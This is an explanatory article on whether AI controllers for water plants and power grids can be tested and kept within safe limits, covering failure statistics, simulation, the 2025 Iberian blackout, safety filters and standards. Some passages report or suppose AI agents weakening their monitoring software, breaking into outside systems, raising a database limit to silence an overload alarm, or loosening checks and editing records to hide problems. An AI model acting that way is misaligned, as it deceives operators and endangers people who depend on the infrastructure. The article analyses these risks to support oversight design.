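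A controller can also do what its designers asked and still cause harm, because they asked for the wrong thing. Suppose a city trains its traffic signals to minimise the average delay per vehicle. The software may hold a busy avenue on green and keep three cars waiting in a side street for several minutes, since three long waits barely change the average. The average also leaves out pedestrians. Designers can find some of these gaps by asking who or what the objective omits, but they probably won't find all of them, as Luo and colleagues learned in their cooling trials.

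False data can make a controller act wrongly even when the controller itself has no fault. A road detector stuck on "occupied" keeps triggering a green light for an empty street, and a level sensor frozen at "full" keeps the pumps off while the tank drains. An intruder can cause the same failures deliberately, and can choose false readings that look plausible together. Conventional controllers share this weakness, but engineers know which few readings each fixed rule uses. A neural network may combine hundreds of readings, which makes it harder to work out beforehand which sensor faults matter.

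Controllers that each behave sensibly can cause trouble together, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict. If thousands of home batteries run similar software and receive the same low price, they will all start charging at once and may overload the local transformer. If they all stop in response, the price falls and the cycle begins again. Testing one battery would never reveal this. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten controllers to 4,950 among 100.

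Language-model agents may go beyond the task they were given. OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its agents did so, in some cases by breaking into outside systems or weakening the software that monitored them. On a grid, an agent told to clear an overload alarm could raise the line's limit in the database instead of reducing the current, which would stop the alarm while the line kept heating up.

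Agents can also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, warn that a language model may write code that runs without errors but solves a different problem from the one the engineer intended, or may apply a standard meant for another region or voltage level. If the only check is whether the agent finished its task, such mistakes carry over into later calculations and then affect engineers' judgement. Meng and colleagues, who work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, conclude that agents should not make decisions about operating a grid.

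### How much a clean record proves

Knowing the types of failure doesn't tell a utility how often they will happen. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of emergencies, and that each emergency is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n emergencies without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would have given so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives this test, called the 95 per cent upper bound, comes from solving

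(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A controller with 300 clean emergencies behind it could therefore still fail in one out of every 100.

The table shows how long a utility with ten emergencies a year would need to collect a clean record. The last column assumes a company with 43 plants, the number K-water has equipped, each with ten emergencies a year.

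| Failure rate to rule out | Clean emergencies needed | Years at one plant | Years at 43 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 70 |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from 30,000 emergencies to about 47,000. The figures for 43 plants are also optimistic, because one storm can hit ten plants that run the same software, and those ten emergencies may provide little more evidence than one. Strictly, the count restarts whenever engineers retrain the controller.

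The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. Zhan and colleagues recorded no safety violations in 2,000 hours, which is compatible with a true rate of 1.5 violations per 1,000 hours, or about 13 a year. The real uncertainty is greater because conditions are similar from one hour to the next.

Supporters of AI control can fairly object that no human operator has met this standard either, and nobody has to handle 30,000 emergencies before starting the job. It may be more reasonable to require that the AI fail less often than whatever it replaces. If a conventional controller fails in one emergency out of 20, then 60 emergencies without a failure would be enough to show that the AI does better. But the comparison is difficult because only one controller can run a plant at a time, and the two never face the same emergency outside a simulator.

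### What simulation adds

In a simulator, engineers can put both controllers through the same storm, repeat it with a broken sensor, and cause a blackout without harming anyone. They can also run many such tests. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports detailed simulations of 74 disturbances on a model grid with 2,000 connection points. Each took on average between about one and two and a half minutes to compute. At that speed, eight processes running in parallel could simulate 30,000 emergencies in three to seven days.

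Those 30,000 runs would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of event engineers had included in the simulator. Suppose one real emergency in 100 is of a kind nobody modelled, and the controller fails in half of those. Even if it never fails in simulation, it will fail in at least one real emergency in 200, 50 times the target of one in 10,000. More runs don't help, because they repeat the kinds of event engineers already thought of.

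The modelled events are simplifications too. Alalem Albustami and Taha's model grids leave out some of the devices that protect generators and adjust transformers, and they have not yet compared their results with field measurements. A simulation can also be too short to show a failure. In one of their tests, a program judged a disturbance safe over the two seconds it examined, but all four power plants on that small grid disconnected between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the disturbance.

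### Tests on simulated grids

The best-known tests of AI as a grid operator are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which France's transmission operator, RTE, began in 2019. Entrants write software that runs a simulated grid, usually for several days in five-minute steps, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The software can change the output of power plants, or steer current away from overloaded lines by rearranging the connections inside substations. Rearranging costs nothing, but a substation with N connected elements can have up to 2ᴺ arrangements, which is 1,024 for ten elements and more than a million for 20.

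A person cannot compare this many options in five minutes, and the problem attracted researchers in reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a score. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that entrants used both reinforcement learning and hybrids of several techniques.

Around 2020, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, trained AI controllers to decide how much electricity demand to cut off in the seconds after a fault so that the voltage recovers. The controllers did well on standard test grids. The researchers later acknowledged that controllers of this kind coped poorly with a wide range of operating conditions and faults, and they developed a version that adapts more quickly to new ones.

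The 2026 competition used a grid with 118 connection points, divided into regions. In each region, a simulated opponent tried to disconnect a line without warning about every 32 hours, favoring heavily loaded lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that finished among the top five with no learned decision rule. The controller shortlists actions using quick approximations, simulates the next ten minutes for each and picks the one with the best result. It kept the grid running to the end in 189 of the 208 final scenarios.

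The controller failed in the other 19 scenarios, or about 9 per cent. The organisers made the scenarios hard on purpose, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real grid would fail. But even a strong controller, whose designers knew the rules of the test, failed far more often than once in 10,000. The ten-minute simulations also left out the opponent, so a plan that looked safe could fail as soon as the next line went down. The result is also a problem for supporters of learned controllers, because the controller that achieved it uses rules that engineers can read.

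The same entry shows how a simulator's rules can distort a score. The opponent could start an attack in a region only if every line it could target there was in service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one of those lines switched off in each region when the grid could spare it, which prevented some of the attacks. On a real grid, switching off a line would not prevent a storm, and it would leave the grid more exposed to the next failure. The team used this tactic deliberately and states that it depends on the competition's rule. Software that learns by trial and error could find the same trick without its designers noticing, and they would then overestimate how safe it was.

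In some research systems, a learned model proposes actions and a simulator checks them before the controller acts. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, searches for moves in a similar way, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts its approach to grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that such methods can be highly effective but take longer with every action they check. The simulator should catch many of the learned model's mistakes on unfamiliar days, provided it includes whatever made the day unfamiliar.

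Tests of language-model agents are at an earlier stage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents an agent that diagnoses and repairs faulty simulated grids, using OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. The agent can switch lines, change power plant output or cut off demand. It then recalculates the flows, looks for remaining problems and tries again, up to 50 times. In one example it disconnected a line, found the voltage was now too high at two points and turned down the generators' settings. The researchers tested it on 39 failures in grids with 14, 30 and 57 connection points. By the 3/n rule, even if the agent repaired all 39, its true failure rate could still be almost 8 per cent.

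These tests also concern a grid that has settled into a steady state. Meng and colleagues note that such calculations cannot show whether a grid will stay stable after a disturbance. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a set of standard tasks for grid agents, also covers steady-state studies. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to help during a collapse that lasts 30 seconds.

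### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse of the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a well-documented case of what grid experts did and did not foresee. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the collapse as the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

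The problem was excessive voltage, not a shortage of power. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without delivering any energy. A surplus raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus. The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with Power Magazine's detailed summary, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

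| Local time in Spain | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Power began to swing back and forth across the grid, for a few minutes each time. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to climb. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts |
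| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces began to disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal started to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed |

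The renewable plants made the voltage problem worse because they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Alalem Albustami and Taha estimate that when the plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they absorbed about 100 fewer megavars, the unit of reactive power. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage elsewhere, and protective devices responded by disconnecting more plants.

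Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts and let some generators disconnect above that level, which left little room for error. Power Magazine adds that at some plants the protective devices acted at lower voltages than the rules permitted, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

At 12:32 about 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was idle, partly because operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Staff had to switch the reactors back on by hand, and they ran out of time. According to Alalem Albustami and colleagues, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only fast automatic control could have limited the voltage.

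Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it to handle a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage.

No earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved generators disconnecting one after another as the voltage rose, so nobody had planned for this kind of cascade. Operators responded to the swings by following a protocol that France and Spain had agreed on. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), this included switching in 11 lines, which steadied the grid but worsened the overvoltage. A learned controller rewarded only for damping the swings might well have done the same.

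Experts knew about most of the individual weaknesses behind the Iberian blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that Spain's grid operator had already noticed that renewable plants were not helping to control the voltage, and was waiting for its regulator to approve a change. The paper calls the conditions that day challenging but not unexpected. The causes so closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe that the panel investigating the blackout began by amending the recommendations from that incident. Alalem Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute course of the blackout would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand.

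A year after the blackout, with all the data available, researchers still disagree about what caused its later stages. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) accepts that voltage started the blackout but attributes the subsequent failures to changes in frequency. In the panel's simulations, however, even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. A utility should therefore not expect to describe every such failure in advance.

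Better software might have given a warning. Alalem Albustami and Taha wrote a program that takes a list of possible disturbances and calculates whether each would raise the voltage enough to disconnect more plants. On a model grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged the drop in renewable output as dangerous before it occurred. It flagged 46 of the 74 disturbances on its list, including all 33 that proved dangerous in detailed simulations. On four standard test grids, it caught all 55 dangerous disturbances among the 185 tested. This result is promising, but a program that misses about one in 20 dangerous disturbances could still catch 55 out of 55.

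The program depends on data that control rooms often don't have. Operators usually see the voltage on the transmission grid, while the protective devices react to the voltage inside each plant. When Alalem Albustami and Taha gave the program only transmission measurements, it had too little data to assess 98 per cent of the plants and could not confirm that any disturbance was safe. An AI controller that relied on the same measurements would also lack the plant voltages, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

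*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* attributes the blackout partly to AI, claiming that AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became effectively unresponsive during the disturbance. The official findings do not support this. Neither ENTSO-E's published account of the causes nor Power Magazine's summary of the full report names any AI tool. The causes listed are slow manual switching, poor voltage control by generators and badly set protective devices.

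The paper also misidentifies the trigger as the loss of about 15 gigawatts within five seconds. In the official sequence, the first large disconnection removed 355 megawatts, and the total had reached a little over 2.5 gigawatts after about 78 seconds, when the two countries began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The 15-gigawatt figure may describe the final collapse. The blackout is therefore evidence of how well experts foresee grid failures, but not of how AI performs during one.

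### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from comparing predicted failures with actual ones. Before switching on a controller, a utility could give its regulator a list of the failures it expected. Some years later, outsiders could check how many of the actual failures were on the list. If most were, the utility would have passed the first test, even if the controller had made many mistakes. A single serious failure missing from the list would count heavily against the utility.

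Outsiders could also test controllers on emergencies that the developers had never seen. For the Iberian blackout, engineers could train a controller only on data from before 28 April 2025, then run it through a simulation of the half hour before the collapse. Alalem Albustami and Taha have published their code, so others could build on their model. If the controller kept enough reactive power in reserve, or handed over to a fallback controller in time, that would be strong evidence that learned controllers can cope with a new kind of failure. To estimate how often they cope, testers would need many such emergencies and would have to keep them secret from developers.

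Real emergencies can also serve as trials if the AI calculates its commands without sending them, while the existing controller stays in charge. If 100 utilities ran the same software this way and each had ten emergencies a year, that would give 1,000 trials a year. A first year without failures would rule out a failure rate above about one in 330, and 30 such years would rule out a rate above about one in 10,000. Engineers would still have to estimate what the AI's commands would have done, because the plant would have followed the existing controller's instead.

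Whether failures can be foreseen probably depends on the type of controller. K-water's sensors measure four properties of the incoming water. If engineers divided each property into 100 levels, there would be 100 million combinations, and a computer could calculate the dose for every one. Engineers could then find the strange doses before the plant used them, although they would still miss a pollutant that none of the four sensors detects. An agent that chooses among 20 software tools ten times in a row has about ten trillion possible sequences, before counting what it enters into each tool, and engineers can test only a tiny sample of them.

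## Whether limits can be enforced on a learned controller

Utilities could tolerate unforeseen failures if something outside the controller kept the plant within safe limits whatever the controller commanded. Control engineers have a good method for enforcing a single physical limit, such as the lowest safe level in a tank, but it works only while the sensors and the model of the plant are accurate and the plant has enough spare capacity to correct a problem.

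### Taking control away from the AI

Simplex is an early design for enforcing limits on an untrusted controller. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting industrial controllers from intruders, sums it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". The untrusted controller runs the plant while a monitor compares the plant's condition with its limits. If a breach is near, a decision module hands control to a simpler fallback controller. Engineers verify every part except the untrusted controller. By 2012 they had used the design in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

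At a water plant, the AI might choose pump speeds to save electricity, with a fallback controller that fills the tank whenever the water drops below a set level. The decision module has to switch to the fallback while it can still refill the tank in time, so it switches some distance before the water reaches the real limit. A later version of Simplex moved the decision module and the fallback onto a separate processor so that a crash on the AI's computer would not disable them. S3A also monitors that computer for signs of tampering, because an intruder can do a lot before the effects appear in the water level.

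Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought on what makes such a system trustworthy. Some engineers focus mainly on verifying the fallback controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Others assume nothing about the quality of the fallback. Their software repeatedly simulates the fallback from the plant's present condition and stores the latest course that stays within the limits. The plant can return to that stored course at any time.

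*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned controllers because verifying them completely is infeasible. The learned controller stays in control only as long as the engineers' assumptions about the plant hold.

Simplex switches everything at once, so the utility loses the benefit of the AI until it switches back. Shielding instead checks each command and replaces only the dangerous ones with safe ones, so the AI stays in charge of the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a strict version, in which a command counts as safe only if some series of later commands could keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. If the AI's command falls outside the set of safe commands, the software moves it to the edge of that set.

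Computing the full safe set for a city's water network or a national grid can take far more time than a controller has. Control barrier functions reduce the computation by replacing the search through all possible futures with one inequality that the software checks at every step.

### A reservoir with a floor

Let h be the distance between the plant's present condition and its limit. The rule for a controller that acts in steps is

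h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that the engineers choose. It sets how much of the remaining margin the controller may use up in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller γ keeps the system further from the limit.

Suppose a reservoir holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the town wants at least 1,000 in it at all times in case of a fire. The margin h is 200. The town uses 150 cubic metres an hour, and the AI wants to pump in only 20 during the next hour because electricity is expensive. The margin after that hour will be

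h(next) = 1,200 + inflow − 150 − 1,000 = 50 + inflow

With γ = 0.5, the reservoir must keep a margin of at least 100, half its current margin. That requires an inflow of at least 50, so the safety filter raises the command from 20 to 50, the smallest change that satisfies the rule, and the level falls to 1,100. If the AI keeps commanding 20, the filter raises the command to 100 in the second hour, 125 in the third and 137.5 in the fourth. The level falls to 1,050, then 1,025, then 1,012.5, getting closer to the floor without reaching it.

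*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in two lines that this always works. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the starting margin. Since 1 − γ is positive, (1 − γ)ᵏ is also positive, so a reservoir that starts above the floor stays above it.

Nothing in the calculation depends on how the AI arrived at 20, so the guarantee also covers commands that nobody has tried.

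*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out another weakness of the usual filter, which minimises the change to the current command without counting the later corrections this makes necessary. In the reservoir, adding only 30 cubic metres to the AI's first command leads to much larger corrections in the next three hours, when electricity may cost more.

### Where the guarantee stops

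Suppose the level sensor reads 200 too high. The reservoir still holds 1,200, but the filter receives a reading of 1,400 and calculates a margin of 400. The AI's command of 20 would leave an apparent margin of 270, above the required 200, so the filter passes it. An hour later the reading is 1,270. Another command of 20 would leave an apparent margin of 140, above the required 135, so the filter passes that too. After the second hour, the true level is 940, 60 below the floor.

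The filter's arithmetic is correct. From here it would start raising the AI's commands, but it would only keep the true level above 800, because it would be enforcing a floor 200 lower than the real one. Comparing the level reading with the water meters would not expose the fault, since the reading falls by exactly the right amount each hour. To find it, the utility would need a second level sensor or someone to check the level in person.

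The same weakness appeared in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) cite in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and its designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that software met its safety requirements. They attribute all the software failures behind such accidents to the requirements themselves. If infrastructure follows the same pattern, choosing the right rule for a filter will be harder than proving that the filter obeys it.

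A wrong model of the plant has a similar effect to a wrong sensor. The filter in the example is set for demand of 150. If a main bursts in the fourth hour and demand jumps to 200, the level ends at 962.5, even though the filter ordered the correct inflow for normal demand. Engineers can allow for a burst by setting the filter for demand of 200 every hour. It would then order 100 in the first hour instead of 50, and the utility would pay for extra pumping every day that no main bursts.

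A plant may also lack the capacity to meet the rule. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 100 cubic metres an hour. While demand stays at 150, the reservoir loses at least 50 an hour, and no command can keep the level above the floor for long. The proof above assumes that a suitable command exists at every step, which soon stops being true here. γ affects only how early the problem appears. The table assumes that the AI requests 20 every hour and that the filter changes this request as little as the rule allows.

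| γ | Inflow in each hour | Level when the rule first requires more than the pump can deliver | Time left above the floor at full pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 1,150, after one hour | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 50, then 100 | 1,050, after two hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 20, then 80 | 1,000, after two hours | None |

A cautious filter gives operators three hours to find more water or ask people to use less. If they find none, they have to cut 50 cubic metres an hour from someone's supply.

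*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) found the same problem on a simulated grid with 39 connection points. The researchers added filters to several inverters, the devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. Using only local measurements of frequency and how fast it was changing, the filters had to keep the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of its normal value. After a sudden 525-megawatt rise in demand, the frequency stayed within the limit everywhere with the filters, but fell too low at several points without them. When the researchers capped the inverters' power, however, two of them reached their maximum and the frequency at one dropped below the limit.

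The filters also had to respond quickly. They caused no breaches when they responded in less than about 12 milliseconds, but slower filters let the frequency fall too far. This began at shorter delays in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model the researchers had used for the design, so an engineer relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the safety of a slow filter. The filters corrected conventional controls, so the experiment is evidence about filters but not about AI.

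A filter protects only what h measures. Suppose the town in the example has three districts that each use 50 cubic metres an hour, and it has to cut total use by 50. It could reduce each district's supply by a third or shut one district off completely. The reservoir level would be the same, so the filter would accept either. An AI could therefore shut off the same district every time for years without breaking a limit. Engineers could add a minimum supply for each district, but someone would first have to decide what minimum is fair.

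Limits on individual devices can also fail to protect the system those devices share. If 100 home batteries charge at once, each at its 10-kilowatt limit, they draw twice what a 500-kilowatt transformer can carry. *STEMS* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with cooling. On a summer afternoon, many buildings cool their rooms just before electricity becomes expensive, and together they overload the grid. The remedy is a shared limit on the total, but then the devices have to communicate and there must be a way to divide the allowance, which again raises the question of who gets less.

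Grid researchers have not solved this yet. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists open questions about filters on individual grid devices, including how to choose local conditions that are compatible with each other, whether the devices will have enough power and energy to meet them, and whether the grid stays stable when filters interact with different kinds of equipment.

### The limits grid operators already work within

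Grid operators already have much of a safety envelope in writing. Each line and transformer has a rating for the power it can carry without overheating, and often a higher emergency rating for limited periods. Each part of the grid also has a permitted voltage range. The N-1 rule tightens these limits, so a line at 70 per cent of its rating may already be a problem if losing a neighbouring line would push it to 110 per cent.

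These limits come with deadlines for correcting a breach. Under NERC's standards, a breach that could set off cascading failures across the wider grid may last no more than 30 minutes, and some such limits have shorter deadlines. After the sudden loss of a large power plant, operators generally have 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand. The standards allow this time because a storm can take out a line and overload a neighbouring one before any person or program can respond.

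A filter for a grid therefore has to handle breaches that have already happened. If it accepts only commands that remove an overload completely, it might reject one that would halve the overload, and leave the grid worse off. The barrier rule can handle this because it also works when h is negative. Suppose a line is carrying 100 megawatts too much, so h is −100. With γ = 0.5, the overload must fall to 50 megawatts or less after one step and to 25 or less after two. A controller that acts every five minutes would bring it below 2 megawatts in 30 minutes, after six steps.

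A utility could use the same deadline to decide when to take over from the AI. If the overload has not shrunk as the rule requires after two of the six steps, the utility could switch to the fallback controller with 20 minutes left.

Checking a command against the whole envelope takes a lot of computation, because the filter has to evaluate the present flows and what would happen after each of thousands of possible failures. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* uses a simplified, linear model in which line flows change in proportion to the controller's adjustments, so a filter can calculate them quickly. But this model leaves out some of the behaviour that matters in a collapse.

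Written limits can also be wrong. During the Iberian blackout, a filter that perfectly enforced Spain's 435-kilovolt limit would have let the voltage rise to a level at which some plants were already disconnecting.

### What tests with and without filters have found

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on water. The researchers simulated pumps that fill rooftop tanks in tall buildings. The tanks also supply water for fighting fires. Each hour, a learned controller used data on demand, electricity prices and carbon emissions to decide how much to pump. The researchers scored risk by how far the tanks were from half full and how much power the pumps drew.

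Under the enforced limit, the risk that the learned controller has built up by each hour of the day may be at most a set percentage higher than what a conventional controller would have built up. The researchers tested the controllers on a year of data for 20 buildings, then repeated the test with large random errors added to the demand.

| Controller | Average energy cost, normal demand | Worst risk score, normal demand | Worst risk score, disrupted demand |
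|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned, no limit | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned, trained to keep average risk low | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned, enforced limit of 40 per cent extra risk | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned, enforced limit of 80 per cent extra risk | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The enforced limit held in every test case, but it reduced the savings. Without a limit, the learned controller cut energy costs by 16 per cent compared with the conventional controller. The saving fell to about 9 per cent with the looser limit and about 6 per cent with the stricter one. Training the controller to keep its average risk low preserved more of the saving, but its worst day was still more than twice as risky as the conventional controller's.

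The limit in this experiment is weaker than a minimum water level for the reservoir because it depends on the conventional controller's worst score. When demand became erratic, that score doubled, so the learned controller could take more risk as well. A utility that used this method would know that the AI was never much worse than the old controller, but not whether the tank always held enough water for a fire.

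Training alone reduces breaches of limits but does not eliminate them. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) tested two learned pump controllers on 330 cases from a network's history. The one that learned only to respect the limits reduced breaches by 93 per cent, to 661, and raised costs by 1.1 per cent. The other, which also learned to save money, had 1,192 breaches and cut costs by 0.2 per cent.

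Results on simulated grids are similar. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a controller that learned in training to avoid breaching limits and had no filter. When the grid was left alone, voltage violation rates ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent, depending on the month. The controller reduced them to below 0.5 per cent.

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compares the same algorithm trained with and without a safety layer that corrects dangerous commands. The controller had no voltage violations during training with the layer. Without it, violations were high at first and fell only after about 500 rounds, which would be unacceptable for a controller learning on a real grid.

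Filters that can't guarantee a limit will hold produce weaker results. Zhang and colleagues simulated eight Texas buildings over a year, using barrier functions to limit battery charge, each building's power use and the total load on the grid. Their controller broke a safety limit in 5.6 per cent of hours, compared with 15.5 to 23.1 per cent for six other learned controllers. It also had the lowest electricity cost, so the filter didn't visibly harm performance. But the controllers also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

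Zhang and colleagues say their method gives mathematical guarantees, but a violation rate of 5.6 per cent amounts to about 490 hours a year. The guarantee applies only when a safe command exists. When none does, their software takes emergency measures, such as stopping battery charging and reducing heating or cooling. In simulated power cuts the violation rate rose to between 8 and 11 per cent, which the researchers attribute to batteries running too low during long outages in cold weather.

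*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield that simulates each action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would overload. On a small simulated grid that had just lost a line, a learned controller lasted an average of 50 steps out of 200, and its most heavily loaded line reached 121 per cent of its limit. With the shield it lasted 158 steps, but the peak was still 114 per cent. Blocking actions does not remove an overload that already exists, such as one caused by a storm. On a much larger grid, the unshielded controller already survived all 200 steps, and adding the shield alone slightly raised the peak loading.

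Malik's paper is weak evidence because it gives two different descriptions of what the shield does with a blocked action and still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. The results are plausible mainly because they agree with the better experiments.

Research outside infrastructure suggests that a safety filter need not reduce a controller's performance if the filter is accurate. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), controllers with a valid filter performed simulated safety tasks as well as or better than unfiltered ones and had no violations. With an approximate filter, they had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered controllers. A grid filter would probably be approximate, since nobody has an exact model of a national grid.

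All of these results come from simulations. In the field trials of Google's cooling software, engineers could guarantee that commands stayed within limits, but not that temperatures did. The experiments suggest that a few well-measured limits can be enforced on a pump or a battery. For a whole grid, the evidence so far shows only that filters make breaches less common.

### What functional-safety standards require

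Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment, such as emergency shut-off valves, that must work to prevent an accident. Under its main standard, IEC 61508, engineers identify the hazards, decide how much they must reduce each risk, and give each safety function one of four integrity levels. A function that is needed no more than once a year must fail less than one time in ten at level 1, and less than one time in 10,000 at level 4.

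Because testing alone can rarely establish such low failure rates, engineers also rely on understanding how the equipment works and showing that its design meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learned behaviour can seldom be understood this way, and that random testing and red-teaming (having experts try to make a system fail) give very little confidence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at any safety level above the first.

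ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, discusses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The last, which is the Simplex approach, lets a utility use a neural network without certifying it. The report also sorts AI by how well existing methods can establish its safety. Engineers can develop some simple models under present standards, but for others no known set of methods is enough.

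TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a utility to comply with. The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, along with guidance and worked examples.

The AI's quality still matters when the AI is outside the safety function. Suppose a fallback controller fails one time in 1,000 when the plant needs it. If the AI makes the fallback necessary once a year, the plant can expect a failure about every 1,000 years. With the same fallback, that interval falls to about 19 years if the AI makes it necessary once a week. A utility therefore has to know how often its filter intervenes and treat a rising rate as a warning.

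Driverless cars come under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers accidents that happen when nothing has broken. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, it emphasises defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it has left them, and triggering a safe fallback. The same approach would suit a dosing controller. Engineers could allow it to act only while turbidity stays within the range of its training data, and have conventional dosing take over when a flood pushes turbidity outside that range.

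Standards also address the risk of choosing the wrong limits. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps and consider three the most difficult and failure-prone: analysing the hazards, checking that the safety requirements cover them all, and assembling the case that the system is safe. They found that AI companies' and governments' safety frameworks mostly left out this work and relied on adjusting the model itself. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the model that might fail is also the safeguard.

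### Tool permissions are weaker than physical limits

Developers usually restrict a language-model agent by deciding which software tools it may use. A water company might let an agent read every sensor but change only the pump's inflow, and only between 0 and 100 cubic metres an hour. This is much better than instructing the agent to be careful. Dai and colleagues write that "prompts are not enforceable constraints", whereas the software rejects any inflow setting outside the permitted range.

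But the permission limits each command, not the reservoir's level. An inflow of 20 is within the permitted range every hour, so the agent could order it repeatedly, and a reservoir that started with 1,200 cubic metres would be empty in a little over nine hours. Dai and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints, which concern the content of an AI's output, from structural ones, such as capacity limits and the conservation of flow, which have to hold at every moment. A tool permission fits neither category well, because it controls what the agent can act on but does little to constrain the condition of the plant afterwards.

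Useful agents tend to need broad permissions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that rescues failed physics simulations, which requires permission to change their settings and rerun them. With the same access, the agent could get a simulation to finish by loosening the accuracy requirement or removing the check that revealed the problem. On a grid, an agent with permission to update equipment records could similarly hide an overload.

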